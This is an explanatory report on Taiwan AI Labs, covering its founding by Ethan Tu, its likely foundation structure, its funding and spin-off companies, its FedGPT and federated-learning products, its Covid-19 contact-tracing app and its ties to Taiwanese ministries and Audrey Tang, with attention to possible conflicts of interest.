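# Taiwan AI Labs: its funding, its governance and its place in Taiwan's AI policy

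## What kind of organisation is Taiwan AI Labs, and who runs it?

Taiwan AI Labs (台灣人工智慧實驗室, "the lab") is an artificial intelligence research organisation in Taipei. Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾), a Taiwanese software engineer, started it in 2017 and is still its public face. The lab describes itself as non-profit. It works mainly on medical AI, speech and language software, tools for cities, and the detection of organised manipulation on social media.

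Tu was well known in Taiwan long before the lab. In 1995 he created PTT, a text-only bulletin board that became the island's largest online forum. According to *講者介紹*, a speaker biography from Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS, he led a programming team at the genome institute of the US National Institutes of Health, then spent 11 years at Microsoft, where he directed AI research and development for the Asia-Pacific region and worked on the voice assistant Cortana. Tu explained his return in 工業技術與資訊 (2019), the monthly magazine of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute. By 2015, he wrote, he believed AI would change industry everywhere, as the internet had. He also wrote that Taiwan had plenty of first-rate software people, but most were building their careers elsewhere. He wanted to do non-profit AI research on local problems with Taiwanese staff.

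The science ministry spoke publicly about the plan for Taiwan AI Labs on 27 April 2017, a date sometimes mistaken for the lab's launch. The next day, Taiwan Today's *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (2017) reported that the lab would open later that year and called it "privately funded", with money from local companies. The lab existed by 1 September, when a Taipei magazine ran the article that appeared in English as Taiwan Today's *Era of artificial intelligence dawns in Taiwan* (2017). On its own timeline, however, the lab says it launched "in collaboration with" the ministry. Both descriptions can be true, since a ministry can sponsor a body that companies pay for, but they give different impressions of whose project it was.

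By 2019 the lab had built or was developing products in three fields. The best known was Yating Transcript, which turns speech into text. Tu said it ranked first among Google Play downloads in its first week, and that his team added a subtitle mode after noticing that deaf and hard-of-hearing people were using it. In medicine the lab was working with Taipei Veterans General Hospital on software that finds brain tumours in scans, with a Taipei emergency department on sepsis warnings, and with the disease control agency on recognising malaria. In Tainan it took 360-degree aerial photographs of one district so that inspectors could use them to check bridges and buildings.

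The lab later began working on information manipulation, which is now the subject of much of what Tu says in public. It built a platform, Infodemic, to track coordinated accounts and the stories they spread, and in April 2024 it published a report on manipulation around that year's presidential election. It also offers FedGPT, a language model product for organisations that want to keep their documents in-house. Two business directories give rough, undated staff figures. The Org's *Taiwan AILabs* lists between 51 and 200 employees, and village.do's *Taiwan AILabs* lists 126. The lab says it opened a second research base in the southern city of Kaohsiung in 2022.

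Three public bodies appear often in the lab's history. The Executive Yuan is Taiwan's cabinet. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) sets science policy and funds research. Until July 2022 it was the Ministry of Science and Technology, the ministry involved in the 2017 announcement. The NSTC is also the central authority for the AI Basic Act, Taiwan's framework law on AI, under Article 2 of the official text from the president's office, *人工智慧基本法* (總統府, 2026). The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) was established in August 2022, with the programmer Audrey Tang as its first minister.

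The lab also mentions federated learning in nearly everything it says about itself. This is a way for several institutions to train one model together while each keeps its own data. Suppose Hospital A has 1,000 chest X-rays, Hospital B has 3,000, and neither may share its images. A coordinating server sends both hospitals the same starting model. Each trains its copy on its own X-rays and returns only the model's adjusted numbers, called weights. If one weight is 0.40 after A's training and 0.60 after B's, the server averages the two in proportion to each hospital's number of images, which gives (1,000 × 0.40 + 3,000 × 0.60) ÷ 4,000 = 0.55. It does this for every weight, then sends the merged model back to both hospitals for another round of training. The finished model has learned from all 4,000 X-rays, though none has left its hospital. The weights can still contain traces of the records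 used in training, so the method reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

Tu's own explanations are sometimes looser than this. La Razón's *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados* (2026) reported that he described to Latin American and Spanish journalists a technology that takes the AI to the hospital and gives its answer there, with no private information stored on outside servers. Strictly, that is a model running on the hospital's premises, which protects data while the model is in use. Federated learning protects data during training, and a system can do either without the other.

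### The foundation

The lab's legal form is still unclear. "Taiwan AI Labs" could be the name of a company, a foundation, or a project shared by several bodies. The obvious candidate is the Taiwan AI Development Foundation (台灣人工智慧發展基金會), because the PTS biography lists Tu as both founder of the lab and chair of the foundation.

The foundation, 台灣人工智慧發展基金會, describes its own activities in *一一四年度補助案成果報告書* (2025), a report to the foreign ministry on a travel grant. It had sent one person to Cyber Week, a security conference in Tel Aviv, in December 2025 to speak on a panel and meet Israeli research institutes. In the report, the foundation says it has long been committed to using AI against cognitive warfare (the attempt to sway a population through the information it receives) and describes its work on federated learning. Both are signature subjects of the lab, but the report never mentions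 the lab by name.

The same man heads the foundation and Taiwan AI Labs, and the same work appears under both names, so the foundation is most likely the legal entity and "Taiwan AI Labs" the name it uses for its research. This is an inference, as no charter or court registration has been found that confirms it or shows when the foundation was registered.

The ministry that supervises the foundation is also unconfirmed. In Taiwan, a foundation needs permission from the ministry responsible for its purpose, which then oversees it. The economics ministry (經濟部) has published the charters of the private foundations it licensed, in a collection that dates from about August 2021. Neither the lab nor its foundation is among the 61 entries, so either the foundation registered later or another body supervises it. That body could plausibly be the NSTC, which supervises foundations and maintains an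 open dataset about them, *National Science and Technology Commission Supervises the Foundation for Information* (2013), but the dataset's public description doesn't name any of them.

The legal form matters mostly because it gives "non-profit" a definite meaning. A Taiwanese foundation is a fund of assets that donors have set aside for a purpose, with a board and no owners. The Foundations Act of August 2018 supplies the general rules. Before then, according to the justice ministry's commentary, *財團法人法逐條說明* (法務部, 2018), the Civil Code had only a few articles on foundations, and each ministry filled the gaps with its own rules. The Act has separate chapters for foundations with private endowments and those with government endowments.

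That division affects how closely ministries supervise a foundation. According to the digital ministry's inspection report on a different foundation it oversees (數位發展部, 2024), a ministry may inspect any foundation's property and legal compliance when it thinks this necessary. It must also check government-endowed foundations regularly, which the digital ministry does at least once every three years. If the companies that backed the lab in 2017 also endowed the lab's foundation, it counts as private, and inspection is at the ministry's discretion.

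The charters in the economics ministry's collection show how the rules work in practice. Endowments vary widely. One engineering body began in 1965 with NT$100,000, while an industrialist and his wife endowed another body with NT$40 million. The charters that boards revised after the 2018 Act are more alike. Far East Trade Service, a trade promotion body, has nine to fifteen directors on four-year terms. It must send the ministry a budget by the end of January and, within five months of the year's end, its accounts and a report from the supervisors who check them. The board can change the charter or spend the endowment only if two thirds of the directors attend, a majority of those present agree, and the ministry gives permission.

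A foundation differs most from a company in what it can do with a surplus. The Tze-Chiang Foundation, which alumni of Tsing Hua University set up to promote industrial science, may charge for services, as many foundations do. Under its charter, any surplus must go to the endowment, to research and equipment, or to other spending that fits its purpose. If the foundation closes, its remaining assets go to local government or to a body that the ministry designates, never to an individual or a private firm. The charter also permits investments related to the foundation's work, so a non-profit of this type can hold shares in a business, which is directly relevant to Taiwan AI Labs.

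### The companies of 2018

Taiwan AI Labs has rewritten its "about" page at least once, and an unrelated website has copies of both versions. In the older version, still online in late November 2025, the lab said it had founded five companies in 2018. In the newer one, which mentions events of January 2026, the lab calls two of them strategic partners and omits the other three.

| Company, as the older page names it | Business in the older page | Place in the newer page |
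|---|---|---|
| Yating Smart | Taiwanese speech recognition, Yating Transcript | Strategic partner, as Yating Intelligence; develops FedGPT |
| Zhuoyan | Smart cities and transport | None |
| Taiwan Medical Imaging | Services for smart hospitals | Strategic partner, as TAIMedimg; promotes federated learning |
| Taiwan Genomics | Precision medicine | None |
| Taiwan AI Engine | Computing technology | None |

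The three gaps are weak evidence of what happened to the missing firms, because the newer page replaces the whole history, mostly with government plans and laws. The firms may have closed, changed hands, or just been left out of the rewrite. The change of wording for the other two is more interesting.

Saying that a non-profit "established" a company suggests that it put up the capital and holds the shares. In that case its board can choose the company's directors, and any dividends go to the non-profit, which must spend them on its public purpose. "Strategic partner" suggests two independent parties with an agreement. The lab might then license its software to Yating for a fee, or second staff to it, while somebody else owns the company and keeps the profit. Both descriptions could be true, since a parent can call its subsidiary a partner. Another possibility is that Tu or his colleagues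 founded the companies personally and the older page used "established" loosely. Donor-funded research could then enrich private shareholders, perhaps properly, but outside the rules that bind a foundation.

None of the documents found shows who owns or chairs any of the five companies. Shareholder lists would show which of these arrangements is real and whether it changed between the two texts.

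In practice, the lab and Yating do not seem clearly separate. The older page credits a court transcription system in 2023 to "Taiwan AI Labs' Yating Smart Team", five years after Yating had supposedly become a company. It is even less clear which of them is responsible for FedGPT. The newer page says that Yating develops it, but also that the lab launched it in January 2024. When Taiwan AI Labs (2025) announced a certificate course with Tamkang University that November, it described the course software, FedGPT AgentTeam, as the lab's own platform. A customer buying FedGPT could reasonably be unsure whether the seller is a non-profit or a private company.

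### The board

Tu is the only person with a documented leading role. The Org's chart of the lab shows nobody beneath him, presumably because the directory is incomplete.

His fellow board members matter more than they would in an ordinary company, because a foundation has no shareholders who could vote its directors out. At both Far East Trade Service and the Tze-Chiang Foundation, the sitting board picks the next board, and only a limited number of members may stay on. If the lab's foundation works the same way, a small group controls it and largely picks its own successors. The lab's "about" page has a heading for a board of directors, but no list of names was available.

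The one clue is a December 2026 report in La Razón that the lab's *directivos*, a Spanish word for both senior managers and board members, include a former minister of science and technology. The newspaper doesn't name him. Chen Liang-gee, who was minister when the ministry announced the lab in 2017, is the most obvious candidate, but no document connects him to a seat, and other people have held that office.

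The same article, citing Tu, gives the lab about 2,000 "members" without explaining what they are members of. They can hardly be employees, unless both directories are wrong by a factor of ten or more. They can't be legal members of the foundation either, because under Taiwanese law only associations have members. Tu also presides over the Federated Learning Alliance, a cross-industry group that dates from 2021, and he may have been counting its participants, or everyone who has joined one of the lab's networks. Without a definition of "members", the figure can't be used to judge the lab's size.

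## Where does its money come from?

MediaTek, a chip designer based in Hsinchu, is the only private backer on record. When the science ministry announced the plan in April 2017, Taiwan Today reported that "local enterprises and investors" were paying for the lab and gave MediaTek as an example. It named no other backers and gave no sums, and no later document does either. The article also mentions NT$5 billion (US$167 million) of state spending on AI, but this was not the lab's budget. The government had set that money aside for AI servers and training people, as part of a national infrastructure programme.

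A non-profit foundation has no shares to offer, so the reporter may have used "investors" loosely to mean backers. But if some of the 2017 backers did expect a return, their money must have gone into something that can issue shares, and the five companies of 2018 would be the natural candidates.

The lab must have needed a lot of money early on. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (工研院), whose magazine published Tu's account of his return, wrote in 2019 that he had recruited software experts at high salaries. Tu said he had shown in the first year that he could build a team in Taiwan, and that applications followed in the second. The founding money therefore had to cover perhaps a year of wages while the lab had little to sell. If the lab employed 100 people at a cost of NT$1.5 million each, it would have needed NT$150 million for that year, or about US$5 million. Both the headcount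 and the cost per person are assumptions, though a staff of 100 would fit the rough figures in the business directories.

Andrew Ng, the American AI researcher and teacher, later described the funding differently. In *Andrew Visits Taiwan AI Labs*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, he wrote that "government and private financing" paid for the lab. He probably wrote it before July 2022, because it thanks the Ministry of Science and Technology, which changed its name that month, for helping to organise the trip. Tu had told him that the lab takes on socially important projects, including some that are hard to fund commercially. Projects that customers won't pay for would need money from donors or the state.

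The two descriptions probably refer to different money. "Privately funded" fits the gifts that started the lab, and Ng's phrase fits a working organisation that also earns money from public projects. Neither gives a proportion, and Ng's wording would fit a lab with 5% public income as well as one with 80%. Other descriptions are even vaguer. For example, the business magazine APAC CIOOutlook, in a profile built around an interview with Tu, calls the lab "a government supported organization", which could mean cash, contracts or just goodwill.

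### Products and partners

The lab and its associated companies have many products and partnerships that could bring in money. The table lists them as the lab describes them, and none has a published price or contract value.

| Product or partnership | Customer or partner | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Court speech recognition, 2023 | Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts | The lab's "Yating Smart Team" |
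| FedGPT AgentTeam, 2025 | Two hospitals, Dong Hwa University, Taishin Bank | The lab or Yating |
| AI narration and news tools, 2023 | CommonWealth Magazine | The lab |
| ibokids children's audiobooks, 2025 | Chinatunes Culture, which holds audio rights | The lab |
| Medical imaging models | Clinics and hospitals | TAIMedimg |
| Genomic analysis | Healthcare professionals | TAIGenomics, with the lab's model |
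| Health and security products for the US, 2023 | DSFederal, a US health IT firm | The lab |
| FedGPT certificate course, 2025–26 | Tamkang University | The lab |

FedGPT is the product the lab now promotes hardest. Most commercial language models run on the supplier's computers, and business customers often pay by the token, a small piece of text. FedGPT runs on a server that the customer controls, and Taiwan AI Labs advertises it as a cheaper alternative with predictable costs. The customer pays more at the start, but extra use costs little until the server reaches capacity. The standard version needs only one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip.

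A supplier can earn money from such a system by licensing the software, installing it and adapting it to the customer's work. For example, the lab says it trained a hospital version to correctly transcribe the informal English abbreviations that medical staff use. It also has a version for banks, which Tu promoted in a 2025 article in 波新聞, a small Taiwanese news outlet. He argued that companies don't need a model that knows everything, and that a bank needs one that helps its staff professionally and doesn't gossip.

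The computing for FedGPT may have been fairly cheap. The lab says it trained the models on more than 100 billion tokens of Taiwanese professional material, using 4,600 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At an assumed rent of US$2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to US$11,500. The lab calls this stage "domain-adaptive pretraining", which normally means further training of an existing model, so the figure excludes the far larger cost of training the original model. Engineers and data probably cost the lab much more than chips.

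Either the lab or Yating could be the seller, so it is harder to say who gets the revenue. The lab's press page lists a general manager of industry solutions and a director of core platform products, which are job titles of a software vendor. But Yating's chairman, Cheen Liao, represented his company when the lab announced the Tamkang course. If hospitals and banks pay Yating, the lab may earn nothing from those sales.

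The same problem arises in medicine, where a company uses the lab's research. Taiwan AI Labs says on its healthcare page that TAIGenomics uses the lab's genomic analysis model, and that TAIMedimg supplies imaging models and a federated learning platform. Unless these companies pay a licence fee, donations have in effect funded their product development.

Some of the items in the table are not known to have produced income. In its older history, Taiwan AI Labs says that DeepMets, its software for finding brain metastases, won official approval in Vietnam in 2023 and so entered a Southeast Asian market of 500 million people, but Vietnam has only about 100 million. The approval allowed the lab to sell the software there, though the history mentions no buyer. The lab's partnership with DSFederal, from the same year, is meant to reach the American public health and national security markets. A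 foreign lab could reach US agencies by supplying a local contractor that already knows how to bid, but there is no known contract from this partnership.

The Tamkang course may be worth more to the lab as marketing than as income, because it teaches students to automate office work on FedGPT, and some of them will later work for employers that might buy it. The lab's instructors were due to train 100 students in six groups between November 2025 and June 2026. Students who complete eight hours and pass the assessment receive a certificate from the lab and a university credential that counts towards graduation. The announcement doesn't mention a fee or who pays the instructors.

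The lab keeps only part of the revenue from ibokids, a service that reads children's books aloud in synthetic voices, some of them modelled on well-known voice actors. Tu says that the lab and Chinatunes Culture have licensing agreements with singers and voice actors and share revenue with them. By September 2025 the service had produced more than 100 audiobooks for platforms such as Google, Kobo and Spotify. The partners haven't published how they divide the revenue, so a sales figure would not show how much the lab keeps.

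### Public money

In December 2025 the foreign ministry paid NT$80,499 (roughly US$2,600) towards the Cyber Week trip to Tel Aviv by the lab's foundation. This is the only public payment to the lab, the foundation or the companies with a documented amount, though they may have received others.

The grant report by 台灣人工智慧發展基金會 (the foundation) covers a trip of 6–11 December, originally budgeted at NT$204,500. The foundation's one traveller spent NT$83,676, about 41% of that. The ministry covered 96% of the actual cost and no other body contributed, so the foundation presumably paid the remaining NT$3,177. The traveller joined a panel with managers from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and met an Israeli AI agency to discuss trustworthy computing infrastructure. The foundation reported that it expected one organisation to sign a cooperation agreement with it.

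The grant shows that the state has paid for the foundation to promote its work abroad, and that the foundation has applied for public money in its own name. It does not show how much state support the foundation receives in total. If the lab's annual costs were NT$150 million, as in the illustration above, the NT$80,499 grant would cover about a fifth of a day.

Larger payments are plausible, most likely for the Judicial Yuan's speech recognition system, since courts don't usually get custom systems free. Taiwanese agencies normally publish an award notice, with the winner's name and the price, for contracts above a set value. A notice for the speech recognition system would show whether the Judicial Yuan hired the lab or Yating, but none is known for it or for any other contract with the lab or the five companies. No research grant with a stated amount is on record either.

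MODA publishes a separate record of its subsidies to private organisations and individuals every March, starting with the 2023 budget year. The dataset's English listing calls the ministry the Digital Development Department (2025). A MODA subsidy to the foundation or to Yating should appear there. Grants from the health, economics or science ministries would not, since the dataset covers only MODA's own payments.

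FedGPT could also reach agencies through a framework contract, in which one office agrees terms with suppliers in advance and other agencies order from the resulting list. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Inventory of AI Products on the Government Software Inter-agency Procurement Contract* (2026) is such a list for AI software. A place on it would make FedGPT easier to buy, but any income would depend on later orders.

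Some public support may never appear as a payment. Tsai reported in *Taiwan AI Labs gives priority to medical care*, a December 2019 article in the technology newspaper Digitimes, that Tu listed the data built up by the national health insurance programme and electronic medical records among Taiwan's advantages in medical AI. Access to such data, or to state hospital doctors who label scans, can save a developer a great deal of money. If a private company sells the resulting model, the public has contributed something valuable to it, even if no ministry paid a subsidy.

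### Disclosure

The Taiwan AI Academy Foundation, a separate non-profit that trains people from industry to use AI, has been more open about its donors than Taiwan AI Labs. Its *Empower Taiwan with AI technology* names five founding donors: Formosa Plastics, Chimei, Inventec, Elan and MediaTek. It adds that the display maker AU Optronics joined them in 2018. MediaTek thus backed both organisations, though the source for its backing of the lab is a press report. The academy's page doesn't give the size of the gifts, so readers can't tell whether one company dominates its funding.

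The academy's website files also include, perhaps by accident, a draft of its early accounts under its former name, 財團法人科技生態發展公益基金會. The draft is dated 6 May 2019 and covers 10 July to 31 December 2018. It contains a balance sheet, statements of income, net worth and cash flow, and an auditor's report. The auditors marked it for management to check and for no other use, so its presence on the website doesn't prove that the academy publishes its accounts every year.

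Similar accounts for the lab would resolve most of the questions about it. An income statement would separate gifts, state grants and sales. A balance sheet would show whether the foundation holds shares in Yating or TAIMedimg, and notes on related parties would show whether those companies pay for the lab's models. The academy's accountants worked under special rules for science and technology foundations. If the NSTC supervises the lab's foundation, the same rules probably apply and the council should have its accounts. No public copy is known.

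### The conflict of interest

The lab's funding matters partly because Tu also advises the government. His PTS biography lists seats on the civilian advisory committees for the Asia Silicon Valley development plan and the cabinet's digital economy programme. He also leads the Federated Learning Alliance, is an independent director of Chunghwa Telecom and sits on the board of the Taiwan Creative Content Agency, a public body that supports the cultural industries.

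Suppose officials ask Tu how hospitals should pool their data for AI, and he recommends federated learning. If a ministry then makes it a condition of its grants, every hospital that wants a grant will need a federated learning platform, such as the one TAIMedimg sells. Even if Tu's advice is excellent and sincere, it will have created customers for a company close to him. The same could happen with the cultural agency if it supported licensed AI voices while the lab was selling them.

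A non-profit can gain from this even though it has no owners to enrich. It can hire more people, pay them better and win more influence. The conflict would be more serious if Tu or his colleagues owned the companies, because they would then profit personally.

Taiwan AI Labs uses AI policy to market its products. Its newer history lists Taiwan's AI laws and guidelines alongside the launch of FedGPT and explains how each reduces risk for businesses. It says the AI Basic Act gives companies a "predictable compliance environment" and describes FedGPT as suited to their compliance needs. The 波新聞 article similarly warns of European fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue, then presents Taiwanese trustworthy AI as the answer. Stricter data rules would make that argument more persuasive to customers.

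Public purchasing policy also helps domestic suppliers in general. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Launches Government AI Application Sandbox*, agencies can try AI products in a secure environment before buying them, and one aim is to stimulate Taiwan's own AI software industry. FedGPT would be an obvious candidate, as would other Taiwanese developers' products, but there is no evidence that the lab shaped the scheme or has sold anything through it.

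There are good replies to the charge. In a small country, the people who understand federated learning well enough to advise on it are often the people who build it, and a committee that excluded them would know less. The lab doesn't own the method, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 and any competitor can offer. Tu discloses his posts in a public biography. Keeping patient records inside hospitals also has obvious merits, whoever sells the software.

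These replies are less convincing the more specific the advice is. Many suppliers could comply with a rule that patient data must stay in the hospital, but fewer could comply with a rule that hospitals must use federated learning. The most worrying rule would be one based on a test in which the adviser's product does best. The lab already uses such a test in its sales material, where it tells public agencies that FedGPT scores much better than Chinese and Western open models on "Chinese ideological bias" without saying who designed the measure. A ministry would need to know whether the lab designed it before making it a condition for buying software.

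The known safeguards mainly cover payments. Award notices and subsidy lists show who received public money, and rules like those in the Tze-Chiang Foundation's charter keep a surplus from reaching private hands. Advisory roles need other safeguards, such as a public register of advisers' interests and a rule that advisers leave the room when a decision affects their own organisation. There is no record of either for Tu's two advisory committees, and the lab has published no known policy on conflicts of interest.

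## How close is it to the ministries and to Audrey Tang's digital programme?

The lab had ties with the state months before it opened. On 27 April 2017, Tu presented the plan for it alongside Chen Liang-gee, the science minister, and Audrey Tang, then a minister without portfolio (a cabinet member who runs no ministry). Companies were paying, so the government's role that day was to host the project and lend it credibility.

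Chen and Tang wanted somewhat different things from the lab. Taiwan Today reported that Chen expected it to strengthen Taiwan's AI expertise and support innovation-based growth, alongside the state's own spending on digital infrastructure. Lin (2017), covering the same event in *MOST strives to obtain NT$5B budget to construct crucial AI infrastructure*, described the lab's intended role as an open platform where the public could pool data for research. Tang was more interested in access, and hoped that open-source software and open data would make AI easier to adopt and that the lab would help bring it to universities, non-governmental organisations and small businesses.

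Neither version of the lab's history mentions a public platform of that kind. The lab also moved away from pooling data. By 2021 it was urging industries to share models instead, because privacy concerns kept them from sharing records.

The lab says it also partnered with the transport ministry on a "smart transportation metaverse" in 2019 and a virtual tourism project, Sea and Land Stroll, in 2021. It doesn't explain what the ministry contributed to either.

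### The pandemic

Covid-19 brought the lab much closer to the government. *Taiwan AI Labs Founder Ethan Tu*, a profile from early in the pandemic, describes about a hundred engineers comparing virus genomes and screening more than 2,000 existing medicines for a treatment. The screening pointed to remdesivir, which doctors elsewhere were already testing on patients. Tu said the lab was also developing facial recognition and Bluetooth tools to trace infections and monitor people in quarantine, which would save work for disease control staff and local police. There is no record of whether the police used the facial recognition.

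Tu planned for the chest X-ray tool to assess images after they were uploaded to the National Health Insurance Administration, to help doctors spot Covid-19 early. In its older history, Taiwan AI Labs says the tool received emergency use authorisation in 2020 from the Taiwan Food and Drug Administration (TFDA). Such authorisation can allow a product to be used during a crisis before a full review. The state was therefore a regulator of the tool, and perhaps also a source of data. The lab calls the tool the world's first pneumonia detector with TFDA emergency approval, but the TFDA approves products only for Taiwan. No accuracy figures or count of hospitals using the tool could be found.

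The Taiwan Social Distancing app is the best-documented joint project. MOHW's *Taiwan Social Distancing app available for download* (2021), a health ministry notice of 14 May, credits three co-developers: Taiwan's disease control agency, a government task force on information security, and the lab. In 疾病管制署's *「臺灣社交距離 App」常見問答集* (2021), a set of questions and answers, the disease control agency gave the lab a larger role, saying that the lab had developed the app in cooperation with the cabinet and the agency.

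There is no known contract or commission for the app. The lab says it published the source code in 2020, well before the official launch, so it probably began the work itself and the government adopted it later. If so, the state was a partner and promoter, but not necessarily a customer.

The health ministry (衛生福利部) explained the app to the legislature in *臺灣社交距離 App 在疫情期間之作用及如何有效兼顧防疫、經濟及社會運作* (2022). Every 15 minutes a phone generated a new random code, which nearby phones picked up over Bluetooth and kept for 14 days. Health officials asked users who tested positive to upload the codes from their phones, but users could refuse. Every day the other phones compared the uploaded codes with those they had stored. A match produced a warning if the contact had been close and long enough. The ministry's example was two minutes within two metres of a patient in a hospital. It was then up to the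 person warned to contact the health authorities.

This design reveals little about anyone. The app didn't record location, and according to Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, neither the government nor the developer held a database of personal data. Both the agency and the ministry said the app protected privacy better than the EU's data protection law requires, but that claim would need an independent audit to support it. The lab may not deserve most of the credit for the design, because users had to switch on a phone setting called exposure notification, the name of the system that Apple and Google built into their phones in 2020.

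Very few patients shared their data through the app at first. A forum thread, *Taiwan launches social distancing app*, quotes a 2021 news report in which the deputy head of the epidemic command centre said that people had downloaded the app more than 8 million times, but only 29 users had uploaded their data after testing positive. Taiwan had counted over 5,000 cases since mid-May.

The app could warn a contact only if the patient uploaded her data and the contact also had the app. On those figures, fewer than 0.6% of patients uploaded, and at most about 35% of Taiwan's 23 million people had the app. If users were spread evenly through the population, a warning could have reached about one contact in 500.

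The government pushed the app much harder in 2022. On 27 April it stopped requiring people to register on entering shops and other venues, and encouraged them to use the app instead. Two days later the epidemic command centre, 中央流行疫情指揮中心 (2022), wrote to public bodies asking them to get their staff to install it and to encourage their families to do the same. Ministries were to urge state enterprises, foundations and operators of critical infrastructure to follow. The centre also said that confirmed patients *should* upload their codes, which seems at odds with the promise that uploading was voluntary.

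The Ministry of Health and Welfare (衛生福利部) reported that by 2 May 2022 the app had 9,518,303 installations and 8,083 patients had uploaded codes, up from 29. Infections were also rising fast, so the increase doesn't show how much more willing patients had become to upload codes. The ministry did not report how many warnings the app sent or how many infections it prevented.

### The Federated Learning Alliance

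The lab's first alliance also came out of the pandemic. In 2020, by its own account, it formed the Taiwan Medical Learning Alliance with the cabinet's epidemic technology team and a consortium that runs clinical trials. The broader Federated Learning Alliance followed on 29 January 2021. AI Taiwan, a government website, published the announcement, *“Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance” encourages AI advancement while protecting privacy rights*, but the lab wrote the text.

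According to the announcement, which names no member companies, the alliance was meant to cover medicine, transport, manufacturing, art and finance. In its older history, the lab says it "established" the alliance with seven government bodies: the National Development Council (the cabinet's planning agency), the Financial Supervisory Commission, and the ministries of science, economics, health, transport and culture.

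This would be an unusually broad coalition if all seven had joined as full partners, but "in collaboration with" could equally mean that they only sent officials to the launch. No document from any of the seven describes its role, and the lab's newer history omits the claim.

According to the announcement, the alliance "may also put forth policy suggestions, in line with the Taiwanese government", to promote strategic industries. Any industry group can make suggestions, so this gives it no formal place in policymaking. But the wording suggests that Tu wanted the alliance to work with the government's industrial policy.

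After 2021 the documented activity is nearly all medical. In its newer history, Taiwan AI Labs lists a Smart Healthcare Alliance for testing medical AI across institutions, from September 2021, and a Federated Learning Medical Alliance for hospitals, from that November. A third healthcare group followed in Kaohsiung in 2023. There is no record of comparable groups for manufacturing, art or finance.

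*台灣研發主權AI技術架構首度納美國防供應鏈 Taiwan AI Labs宣佈喜訊* (李, 2026) reports the only figures for results, which come from a June 2026 announcement. They cover DSFed, a platform that the American contractor DS Federal runs on the lab's federated learning technology. DSFed connects more than 20 hospitals and has supported over 80 joint model projects and 30 clinical trials. It isn't clear how many of these involve the alliance or Taiwanese hospitals. The announcement doesn't name the trials, so outsiders can't check what the models did for patients.

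DSFed also brought the lab's technology to the attention of the US government. In 2025 it passed a competitive assessment for Tradewinds, a marketplace where the Department of Defense looks for AI products, and gained "Awardable" status. American agencies can now consider buying it, but the status does not mean that any have done so.

In December 2026 Tu told visiting journalists that Taiwanese public bodies, with the backing of President Lai and the economy minister, support the creation of a federated AI alliance. La Razón reported this in paraphrase, and no statement from the president's office or the economics ministry has been found to confirm it, so Tu's account is the only evidence found for their backing. It is also unclear what he meant, because he had already been president of such an alliance for almost six years. He may have been describing a new body with official status, or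 presenting the existing one to the visitors as new.

### Audrey Tang

Tang became a minister in 2016, took over MODA in 2022 and left in 2024. According to *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025), she later became Taiwan's cyber ambassador and advises on international cooperation in digital governance.

Tang and Tu agree on much, which might suggest that they worked together closely. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, a transcript that seems to date from late 2023, Tang said that Taiwan's guidelines favour running AI on local machines and that the public sector avoids cloud services such as OpenAI's for sensitive work. She drafted her own emails on a laptop, with a model trained on her published transcripts. Tu makes much the same case for FedGPT.

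They differ more on details such as open source. The lab presents open source code as one reason to trust its research. Tang said that open source doesn't guarantee safety. In her view, it helps when many people look for flaws and report them responsibly, which happens in few projects. She also opposed releasing the most advanced models openly before society had strengthened its defences.

The measures Tang described against disinformation mostly help people check who sent a message. Government texts would all come from one short number, 111, and citizens would have free digital signatures. She also pointed to a law that makes platforms pay for losses from scam advertisements that they fail to remove after a warning. The lab instead collects public posts and looks for coordinated accounts, which involves monitoring public conversation in a way that checking a signature does not. A government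 could use both approaches, but it could also adopt everything Tang described without buying anything from the lab.

Tang also put great weight on public consultation. She described Polis, an online tool that shows where otherwise hostile groups agree by having participants write statements and vote on each other's. She had helped to hold four "alignment assemblies", which used such methods to ask the public how AI should behave. No similar consultations appear in the lab's histories.

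Even in contact tracing, the system Tang held up as a success was not the lab's, though both protected privacy. In the one she cited, visitors to a shop or restaurant scanned a code and texted a random 15-digit number to 1922. The venue never saw their phone numbers, and the telephone companies that stored the messages didn't know which venue each number stood for.

Little contact between Tang and the lab is documented apart from the joint appearance in 2017. The lab says its computer-generated presenter, Aiyating, was the virtual spokesperson for a 2023 culture and technology conference that MODA organised with the culture ministry and the city of Kaohsiung. Tang headed MODA at the time, but there is no evidence that she was involved in the choice. When she gave examples of her ministry's partners in AI, she named OpenAI, Anthropic and two research groups, GovLab and the GETTING-Plurality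 Research Network. She didn't name the lab, but because these were only examples, the omission is weak evidence that it wasn't a partner.

Tang regularly publishes her conversations, which makes her contacts easier to check than most ministers'. archive.tw's *Transcript* describes a collection of roughly 2,000 files going back to 2015. Brief searches for Tu's name found no meeting between the two. That isn't conclusive, because the collection consists of speeches, interviews and columns, and might not include a working meeting.

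Tang's departure in 2024 ended few documented ties with the lab. The lab's strongest ties were with the cabinet and the health authorities, and those ties didn't depend on her. Tang and Tu are both now looking for partners in other democracies, but they have no known joint project.

### Tu's public posts

Tu's personal appointments are a separate link to the state. His PTS biography lists them as current, but it is undated and gives no starting dates or terms, so it is unclear which came before the lab's public projects.

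| Body | Tu's post | What it allows him to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chunghwa Telecom, a telecoms company whose largest shareholder is the state | Independent director | Vote on the company's board |
| Taiwan Creative Content Agency | Director | Vote on the agency's board |
| Asia Silicon Valley development plan | Member of the civilian advisory committee | Give advice |
| DIGI+, the cabinet's digital economy programme | Member of the civilian advisory committee | Give advice |

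Tu's voting posts are the furthest from AI policy. An independent director checks a company's management on behalf of all its shareholders, and the creative agency deals with culture. The two committees are closer to the lab's interests, but officials can ignore an adviser. Tu's influence there depends on what he said in the meetings and whether anyone acted on it, and no minutes from either committee were available. His biography is also inconsistent about one of the committee seats. The English version calls him a consultant to the Asia Silicon Valley agency, which could be a different and more regular job.

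### Is it too close?

No reliable source found for this report accuses the lab of being too close to the government or to the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). A critic could, however, point to the lab's stated aim of assembling "a national AI team", which is an odd aim for a body that also wants to be seen as independent.

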